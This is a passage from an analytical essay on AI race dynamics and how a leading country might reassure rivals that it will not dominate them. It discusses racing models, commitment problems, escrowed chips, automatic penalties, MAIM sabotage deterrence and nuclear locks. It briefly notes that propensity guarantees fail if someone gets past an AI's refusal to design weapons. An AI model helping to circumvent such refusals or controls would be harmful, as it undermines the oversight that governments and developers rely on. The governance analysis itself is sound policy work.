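- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

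The prize matters most clearly when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

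With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

A rule against domination could lower e by letting the losers keep their independence and some of the benefits, but only if it improved their position relative to the winner's. If it shrank everyone's payoff by the same proportion, e would stay the same and teams would take the same risks.

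The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes big risks. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low, as the two rows with e = 0.5 show.

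More competitors usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

These results are awkward for anyone who wants to keep power divided. Rivals need information about each other to check that nobody is about to dominate, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. They also recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would leave fewer groups controlling the technology. The model doesn't account for this danger, since it treats any safe AI as a success whatever the winner does with it. It also leaves out governments and bargaining between teams. So it seems more useful as an argument for making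 defeat bearable than for having fewer competitors.

### Is 80% of the pie better than an 80% chance of all of it?

MacAskill gives the leading country a selfish reason to make defeat bearable. In Forethought's essay on making the future better, he argues that the United States should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

On average, the two offers provide the same amount of pie. A country whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its share has no reason to prefer either. MacAskill's claim therefore depends on diminishing returns, meaning each extra slice is worth less than the one before. If value rises with the square root of the share, for example, 80% of the pie is worth 0.89 and the gamble is worth 0.80. The country should then prefer any guaranteed share above 64% to the gamble.

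The size of the pie matters as well. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling is worth the same, and a country that loses simply keeps what it has today. The smallest guaranteed share worth taking in place of the gamble is then:

| Whole pie, compared with present wealth | Smallest share worth taking |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 87% |
| 1,000 times | 25% |
| 1,000,000 times | 6% |

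An 80% share is not enough for the country if the total wealth to be divided is only twice what the country has now, but it is far more than the country needs if the total is a thousand times larger.

Diminishing returns also help when both sides are overconfident. If each of two rivals thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and each values the pie in proportion to its share, both demand at least 80%, and no division can satisfy them. If their values are instead logarithmic and the pie grows a thousandfold, each would settle for 25%.

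Most ordinary people probably get steeply diminishing returns from additional resources. Bostrom (2003) remarks in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money. Political leaders who are already powerful may be similar, and MacAskill expects few of them to want to gamble on a new world order.

For other actors, each further gain may be worth as much as the last, or more. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible values a second galaxy as much as the first. A missionary may want every last soul. A ruler who wants to be supreme might value the final 20% more than all the rest, because it belongs to the only people who could still say no. If value rises with the square of the share, 80% of the pie is worth 0.64, and the gamble is better. Bostrom adds that future technology might let individuals turn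 resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, with no obvious point at which more stops helping. The people with the least reason to share also have the most reason to enter the race, so the contestants may be much greedier than the public.

A better argument for making a deal with rivals is that racing them could ruin everything. If that risk is 10%, an 80% chance of winning falls to 72%, so a guaranteed 80% share is better even for someone who always wants more. This argument works only if sharing reduces the risk and rivals believe the offer.

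### Not knowing who will win

A sure share is also attractive to actors who don't know their odds. Suppose five equally well-placed countries can each have either a one-in-five chance of everything or a guaranteed fifth. The guarantee is better if returns diminish even slightly, or if the countries have any fear that the winner would leave the losers worse off than they are now. Countries with no realistic chance of winning should want a rule against domination in any case.

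Like most insurance, an agreement to share the gains is easier to arrange before anyone knows who will need it. Once one of the five countries has an 80% chance of winning, it may want 80% of the gains. The United States already leads in AI, so some of the uncertainty about who will win is gone.

Uncertainty about who will hold power inside the winning country may last longer. MacAskill warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers. Suppose an American thinks the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and that people like themselves would have a 50% chance of still having a say afterwards. By those estimates, the chance of a US victory that leaves them with a say is only 40%. Likewise, a political party that builds the means to dominate the world may have to hand them to its opponents after the next election.

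This version of the argument is probably the most persuasive to people in the leading country, because they can accept it without doubting that their country will win. It isn't very persuasive to a leader who expects to stay in charge.

### People who die during the wait

Waiting is irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

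In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The calculation behind the 97% figure counts only people who are alive now and compares launching today only with never launching. It also values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one, whereas Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Given these limits, the result isn't a recommendation to accept a 97% risk.

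The best strategy in the paper's later models, which allow for delay, is often to get to AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest once they have the system to study. In terms of the oil well example, building the system is the test drilling and deploying it is the irreversible step.

The best length for the pause depends heavily on the death rate. Suppose safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% now to 15% after one year, 13% after two, 12% after three and 11.5% after four. Bostrom's basic models use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, a typical person has the best chance of surviving to benefit if the launch comes after one year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because many people alive now are young. At 0.75%, the best time to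 launch is after three years. The constant rate is a reasonable simplification over a lifetime, but it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

On the LessWrong forum, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would cite its calculations to support acceleration, even though the calculations assume away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse looking only at the interests of existing people, but that this could be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to gain from faster medical progress, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

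People should differ in how long they want to delay launching advanced AI, because the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. An ageing ruler with access to the best AI might therefore be the wrong person to decide when to launch it.

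However, only some ways of keeping options open delay medicine. If a slower intelligence explosion postponed a cure for ageing, tens of millions more people might die for each year of delay. A ban on claiming other star systems would cause none of those deaths, and neither would a rule that several people must approve any change to a military AI's loyalties. Avoiding those deaths is a strong reason to restrict only the few decisions that would give one actor permanent control.

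### The stars can wait

Delaying space settlement causes a different kind of loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. The loss would be far greater if computers could run human minds.

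Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed, despite what looks like an overwhelming case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could provide. Reducing the risk of losing that future altogether by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand years of deliberation would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by 0.001 percentage points.

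But tiny risks during the wait matter just as much as tiny improvements. If civilisation had a 0.01% chance of permanent collapse in each of those ten thousand years, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. People who care about the very long run should therefore worry far more about danger than delay, and should be happy to leave the stars alone for a few centuries if nothing else gets worse. People who care only about those alive today have more reason to hurry, as Bostrom accepted in 2003.

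### Would waiting need a world government?

Hanson argues that over a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. The long reflection would have to prevent such changes for centuries, which would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson says this would deserve the name "world government". People might also come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep vetoing the end, and the temporary arrangement could last forever.

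Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay that Hanson quotes, adds that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, or one dominant country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But creating either is the sort of decision that people are supposed to put off until they have reflected. Stocker also expects someone to defect. If the first group to reach the stars gains enough, it has a selfish reason not to wait, and the more likely others think defection is, the less they gain by waiting. In the earlier example, a rival that grabs everything has the same effect on those who wait as a disaster does, so a 22% chance of such a rival is enough to make waiting a mistake.

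In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, some commenters replying to Hanson concede that the long reflection sounds dystopian but say the alternatives are worse. One points out that most of human history before the Industrial Revolution was very static, so people may be better suited to a static society than Hanson thinks. The disagreement is partly about values, since Hanson answered that he would prefer an unconstrained "Age of Em", his imagined future of emulated human brains, to an eternal reflection.

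The most promising reply is to ban only a short list of winner-take-all decisions, which should take less power to enforce than a ten-thousand-year halt. Hanson accepts that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important actions, and a short ban is much closer to this than to the long halt. But a short list can miss an advantage that builds up through thousands of ordinary decisions, so a country could obey the ban and still outgrow the rest of the world.

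### Could a well-meaning winner prevent something worse?

Some people would rather see the right actor win than see nobody win. One reason, found in Bostrom's early case for a singleton, is that the right winner would block a worse one. Another is that a decent government with a decisive lead could take more care. MacAskill makes a limited version of this second argument, saying that if the United States were well ahead of everyone else, it could slow down at the crucial time without losing its lead. The racing model supports this, since the leader's safety level rises with its lead.

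Whether this justifies domination depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose a dominant actor that uses its power well is worth 100, one that uses it badly is worth nothing, and a world of divided power is worth 60. An actor should then seek to dominate only if it is more than 60% likely to use its power well. But if its restraint would leave a 50% chance that a tyrant takes over, restraint is worth only 30, and the threshold falls to 30%. The case for benevolent dominance is therefore much weaker when a rule can hold rivals back.

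But every contender can make this argument about itself. If several governments are each 90% sure of their own good intentions, they will all race, and their confidence gives outsiders very little evidence about which to trust. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum essay, lists the belief that "we just need the right people to win the AI race" among over-optimistic solutions to AI safety.

A winner's good intentions may not be enough, because the mechanisms described in Forethought's essay on path-dependence would preserve its mistakes along with its values. A winner who understood this might hand power back, but nobody else could force it to.

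MacAskill prefers a leader made up of several actors. It might be one country with strong protections against a takeover and power spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a fully global project. Any of these could have a large enough lead to slow down, and would have some protection against one person or faction using that lead to take control. But countries outside a coalition would still have to trust it, and they might see domination by six democracies as little different from domination by one.

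## Can a leading country convince its rivals that it will not dominate them?

A country that expects to lead the world in AI may intend to leave its rivals alone. But its rivals have to decide whether to trust it before it can dominate them, since afterwards they may be unable to resist. If they don't trust it, they might attack while they still can. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to reassure them, but a sincere promise may not be enough.

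### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should almost always be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gives is that countries bluff about their strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides, but one side will later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

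Suppose a leading country and a rival have benefits worth 1 in total to divide. Only 0.1 arrives before the leader pulls far ahead, and the other 0.9 arrives afterwards. If the rival goes to war now, it can expect to get 0.3 and the leader 0.5, because the fighting destroys 0.2. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 0.4 for the rival and 0.6 for the leader.

Even if the leader gives the rival all of the first 0.1, the rival needs at least 0.2 of the later 0.9 to match the 0.3 it would get from war. But by the time the 0.9 is divided, the leader will be strong enough to keep all of it. The rival can foresee this, so without a binding guarantee of at least 0.2, it expects only 0.1 from peace and attacks.

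Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general rule for cases like this. If benefits are worth the same whenever they arrive, the rival fights when

W > N + (L − F)

Here W is what the rival can expect from war now, N is everything available now, L is everything available later, and F is what the leader could later secure for itself by force. In the example, 0.3 > 0.1 + (0.9 − 0.9). If something limited the leader to securing 0.7 by force, the rival could count on the other 0.2, and peace would be as good for it as war.

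The problem arises because the shift in power is large and sudden. If 0.3 of the benefits arrived before the shift, the leader could compensate the rival in advance, and neither would need to trust the other. In one version of Powell's model, very patient countries compete for a stream of benefits, and war destroys a fraction d of it. The weakening country attacks if its rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). It would therefore attack to prevent a rise of more than 25 percentage points if war destroyed 20% of the benefits, but it would never attack for this reason if war destroyed half of them. This fits the view that nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. But a cyberattack or a raid on a data centre might look much less destructive.

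Fearon points out that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and a promise not to do so would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

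*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any country develops it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give two reasons to doubt this. Officials who have never dealt with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate a rival's AI programme. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a country might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's best AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

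### Why good behaviour today is weak evidence

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling" and argue that restraint is in the country's own interest, because a war with a near-equal power would do severe harm even to the winner. There is some precedent for this restraint, since at points in the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

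A promise of restraint has to hold even if the United States becomes far stronger than it is now. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country that depends on its trading partners and fears retaliation may behave well for those reasons alone, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave without those constraints. Penalties also become less effective as a country grows richer. If AI made the American economy a hundred times larger, a trillion-dollar fine would hurt about as much as a ten-billion-dollar fine does today.

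The type shift problem is that intentions can change as well. In game theory, a country's "type" is a hidden characteristic, which in this case is how much it would want to use a decisive advantage against others. Standard models assume that a country's type stays fixed, but real governments lose elections, and officials may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest show that if a restrained leader might later turn aggressive with probability p, a rival stays peaceful only when

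p ≤ c / V

where c is the cost of preventive war to the rival and V is what the rival would lose if the leader trampled it. If c = 10 and V = 100, the rival can tolerate a 10% chance of a change for the worse. A 5% chance at each of three elections already adds up to 14%, so even a completely sincere president might fail to reassure anyone.

Most of the American organisations trying to build such AI are companies, but foreign governments may not see much difference between them and the American government. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

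### Four ways to back up a promise

To make a promise more believable, a government can attach a cost to it. Patell and Guest describe four kinds, which differ in when the government pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals, and the cost is 30. Its payoffs are then:

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | If it dominates | If it holds back |
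|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | 70 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | 70 | −30 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | 70 | −30 |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by holding back | 70 | 0 |

In every row, the aggressive government does better by dominating than by holding back. If the cost rises to 120, it does better to hold back in the first and last rows, where it gets 0 instead of −20. With a sunk or installment cost, it still dominates, because −20 is better than −120. It has paid the money either way, so the payment can't affect its choice.

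An aggressive government has more reason than a restrained one to pay a sunk cost to reassure its rivals. Both want to avoid an early attack, but the aggressive government also wants the chance to dominate later. In the basic versions of Patell and Guest's models, it can therefore imitate any signal that a restrained government would send. Sunk costs are more useful as signals in some other disputes, where insincere governments are less willing to pay them. For example, a country that mobilises its troops in a crisis shows that it cares enough to bear the expense, which a bluffing country might not.

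Tying hands and reducible costs can work without revealing the leader's intentions. If the penalty for dominating is larger than the gain, governments that want to dominate and those that don't will both accept it, and neither will dominate. This seems like an advantage because the rival doesn't have to guess what the leader wants, but a large enough penalty is hard to find.

A government usually commits itself by making a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign disapproval would matter less to a country that had outgrown all others, though its leaders might still rather be admired for their country's prosperity than rule the world as tyrants. Patell and Guest think this is probably not enough on its own to make a promise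 believable.

Congress could make a first strike harder to launch by requiring a say beforehand, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons that lasted only a few hours might meet neither condition. The law on covert action also has gaps, since a president can sometimes delay notice or limit it to eight congressional leaders.

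Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons that AI had helped to invent, rivals might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Private assurances avoid this problem, but they prove little because a country that planned to dominate could give them just as easily. Regular talks are still useful because they let rivals notice if the leader's aims begin to change, and both sides can use them to negotiate stronger commitments.

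### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising options, and their main example is escrow. The United States would deposit money or something else of value with a third party, and would lose it if it dominated a rival. In principle, the deposit could be as large as necessary.

If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until after that date to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that it deposit something it could keep using, so the host would never need to return it. For example, it might house many AI chips in a country it had little control over and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit long after American AI had reached some agreed level, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to catch up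 or negotiate.

Setting the right amount is also hard. A small deposit wouldn't deter an aggressive government, and a large one might be politically impossible. As AI made the country richer, the deposit would also become a smaller share of its wealth. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more of, such as historical artefacts. But the risk of losing an artefact, even the original Declaration of Independence, probably wouldn't stop a government that planned to dominate the world.

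Chips seem better for this purpose, since losing them would weaken the country at the moment it attacked. But the number of chips it has left matters most. If the 60% of its chips that the United States kept at home were enough to dominate everyone, losing the other 40% would make domination more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. The United States could also build more chips at home after making the deposit, so rivals would need to know how many it has there as well as how many are in escrow.

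Finally, a country with very powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But the host would need to be brave enough to act against the strongest country in the world, and honest enough not to use the chips for blackmail in the meantime. Patell and Guest also worry that if the United States could make binding commitments, rivals could press it for unreasonable ones.

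### Penalties that trigger themselves

An automatic penalty would not depend on a host being brave enough to impose it. Under what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, evidence that the United States had launched a first strike would trigger a system that locks or destroys some of the country's most important assets. For example, a switch might cut power to its main military data centres.

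The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Countries that opposed sanctions therefore had to win a vote, which is normally required of the countries that want to impose them.

If a rival faked evidence of an American first strike, it could switch off the United States' defences and then attack. A manual override would help with false alarms, but a government that wanted to dominate could use it too. The parties could agree on a milder penalty, such as locking the assets for a limited time, but that might not deter anyone. The more severe the penalty, the more certain the United States would need to be that nobody could fool the sensors.

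The United States might also train new AI systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that building such systems could trigger the penalty, though this would require a way to detect secret projects. They acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow or automatic degradation today, and that it is far from obvious the country should. A foreclosure guarantee, which would block domination instead of only penalizing it, has even greater technical problems.

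### It helps if rivals are unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that it will be very hard to reassure rivals who are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to trample them, though perhaps not impossible with a lot of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They think real rivals will be less certain. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one aggressively.

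A rival with these doubts needs much less confidence in American restraint to refrain from attacking. In the earlier example, a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would dominate it. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it has to be at least 90% confident in American restraint. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, it only needs to be 60% confident, because the chance of being dominated is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, might be enough to raise its confidence to that level.

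A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise only has to last until then. But some of the doubts could disappear quickly if an intelligence explosion began. Reassurance that works today may then fail when people most need it, which is a good reason to start early.

The American government has recently been doing the opposite. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration wants "global AI dominance". They also cite a September 2026 New York Times report. According to its headline, Trump thinks a smart president is all that's needed to rein in AI. That is unlikely to reassure foreign governments, which have no say in who the next president will be.

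Washington has been less consistent in practice. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for dominance. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely accepted. Most of their evidence on China dates from 2025 and early 2026, and a country racing in secret would have good reason to sound relaxed.

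### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals would not have to trust the leader if they could stop it from getting too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a country that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

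*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat could escalate. Rivals might begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting an AI model, and in extreme cases they might destroy data centres or the factories that supply chips. If the threat were convincing, they might never need to carry it out, because each country would avoid projects that looked provocative.

In terms of Powell's model, sabotage prevents war by stopping the sudden shift in power. But it also gives a rival less to lose by acting on a suspicion. If sabotaging the leader would do the rival 1 unit of harm, compared with 10 for going to war and 100 for being dominated, the rival should sabotage the leader when it sees more than a 1% chance of being dominated. The leader would have to look almost perfectly harmless to avoid sabotage, and sabotage that seemed likely to do the rival little harm could still lead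 to a war.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that such plans assume outsiders can observe and interrupt some stage of AI progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also questions whether rivals could observe this progress. Unlike a missile launch, a better training method may be invisible from outside. False alarms are also a danger. If a country had a 5% chance each year of mistaking its rival's ordinary progress for a bid for dominance, it would have about a 40% chance of making that mistake at least once in ten years.

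Other critics doubt that the threats would be stable or believable. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM invites miscalculation because it never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which Rendall and colleagues cite when they say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless.

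In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would willingly let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If countries will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, they argue, it is better to agree on measures that make this less dangerous. Patell and Guest object that when Hendrycks and Khoja claim "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), they ignore the possibility that states could deliberately build trust.

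*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that countries could get better at monitoring and disrupting each other's projects. It would also help if they all knew about the threat of sabotage, since, according to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence fails if an important decision-maker doesn't already believe in the threat. That paper predicts that any such system will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build. The system could still gain time for safety research. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as an emergency measure than as a permanent way to keep power divided.

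### Keeping rivals level

A leader could also reassure its rivals by not getting far ahead. Fearon observes that a rising country may have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make compensating gains, and it sometimes did. A modern equivalent might be selling rivals advanced chips or giving them access to the best AI models.

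This approach avoids the commitment problem because the leader gives up the power to break its promise. But a balance of AI is harder to measure than a balance of territory. Rendall and colleagues point out that people can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two countries might each conclude that they were ahead and could win a war, or each might think it was falling behind and hurry.

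A close race could also be less safe, as the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests. Officials who think that losing to a rival would be unbearable may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, an attitude that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Even a perfect balance of power might not prevent war if striking first gave a large advantage. Fearon gives the example of two equally strong gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can safely turn around.

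Fearon points out that repeated dealings don't help the gunslingers, because a man who has been shot can't retaliate in the next round. Countries could retaliate under an arrangement MacAskill suggests in Forethought's essay on making the future better. The United States could promise to build only a certain amount of new electricity generation each year, and China could respond by doing the same. If either country cheated, the other would notice and speed up too. This is promising for power stations, which are large and slow to build, but less promising for software that might give one country a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

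### Building it together

If several countries developed the most advanced AI in a single joint project, no member would have to trust another to share it later. Each could have staff on site and a vote on what to do next. MacAskill regards a project that includes China as extremely infeasible in the present political climate, but notes that this climate could change. Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of fighting, and Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars.

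Rendall and colleagues compare proposals like this with the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and expect some of the same obstacles. They are more optimistic about joint research on safety. Such research would not stop one country from winning, but it would increase the chance that the winner knew how to make its AI do what people wanted.

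A joint project could also become very powerful itself. Forethought's essay explains how it might gradually turn into something like a world government. Somebody has to decide whose instructions a superintelligence follows, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board. If superintelligent workers then made up more than 99% of the economy, the board would decide what happened next for everyone, including whether to hand power back to the member countries. So the members would need to settle the board's voting rules early, as Intelsat's members did when they built the first global satellite network.

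A smaller project without China would be easier to set up. MacAskill suggests that it might have a larger lead than any one country could, and that outsiders might find its promises easier to believe. The second claim is plausible only if the project's members disagree enough to restrain one another.

### Allies who make the chips

A leading country that depends on others for its chips is already less able to dominate them. Essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Forethought's essay argues that these countries would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because further progress would depend on chips, and the factories and machines that make them take a long time to build.

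Allies could increase this power by building more data centres or more advanced chip factories. As of August 2025, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was building plants in Germany and Japan, but not for the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that those countries could build plants for those chips too.

This arrangement works somewhat like escrow, except that it already exists and the United States doesn't have to volunteer for it. Its weakness compared with escrow is that allies can withhold new chips but can't take back the ones they have sold. If the leader's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, a complete cutoff would leave it with half the chips it would have had after one year, and a quarter after two. But the cutoff would come too late if better software could give the leader a decisive advantage on the chips it already had. The leader would also have a strong incentive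 to build its own chip factories, perhaps with the help of its AI.

Allied leverage would probably reassure the allies most. China would not control Dutch machines or Japanese factories, so it would have to hope that their owners objected to American domination. Concentrating production in Taiwan is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

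### The dilemma of the single leader

A large lead gives a country time to be careful, but it also makes the country more threatening. Suppose AI capability doubles every month during an intelligence explosion. A country six months ahead of its nearest rival would be 64 times as capable. It could stop for five months to work on safety and still be in front, but it might also be able to dominate everyone else. A country one month ahead would be only twice as capable, which is much less alarming, but it couldn't stop for more than a month without losing its lead.

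Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume China won't attack first, and that the United States could then pressure or disarm it without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the American government would want to use the lead for safety. Even if it did, an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

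In Forethought's essay, MacAskill considers a more cooperative version, in which China lets the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of its sovereignty. Both countries could be better off if the alternative was a race that the Chinese government might not survive. MacAskill calls this "a hard ask", and the commitment problem explains why. China would have to give up its bargaining power before receiving its share. Monitoring chips and researchers could show whether the United States was following the agreement during the explosion, but it couldn't force the United States to share the benefits once it had won.

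Some ways of using a lead carefully would also spread power. For example, MacAskill suggests that the leading country could choose not to pool its companies' chips. Pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. The country could also keep human decisions essential as AI speeds up research. Both measures would slow the explosion and make it harder for a small group to take over. But the government could drop either measure whenever it liked, so rivals would still have to trust it.

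The most convincing thing a leader could do is let its rivals catch up. An aggressive government might willingly sign treaties and pay deposits while it waited for a chance to dominate, but it would find it much harder to give up that chance. A well-meaning government might also refuse, because a rival that caught up might then pull ahead. The former leader would have to rely on that rival's promise not to dominate, which is the same promise it had been unable to make believable itself.

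## Can technology make a move to dominate impossible?

Escrow and other costly signals would leave a country able to break its promise, but a foreclosure guarantee would take away the means.

Patell and Guest divide guarantees about AI into guarantees about capabilities and guarantees about propensities. A guarantee about capabilities would ensure that a country's AI systems couldn't do the things most likely to produce a decisive advantage, such as designing a weapon that could find every enemy submarine. A guarantee about propensities would ensure that the systems always refused to do such things, even if they were able to and the president asked.

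Capabilities are hard to remove because they tend to develop together. An AI that gets better at engineering in general will probably get better at designing weapons, so developers would have to suppress that skill deliberately. An AI that refuses to design weapons still has the skill, and anyone who gets past the refusal can use it.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

Governments already lock some of their most dangerous weapons. A permissive action link is a device that stops a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these devices for every nuclear weapon that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) says the locks guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue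 American troops and allies, and that allies were the original concern. One weapons designer thought that bypassing a lock should be extremely difficult.

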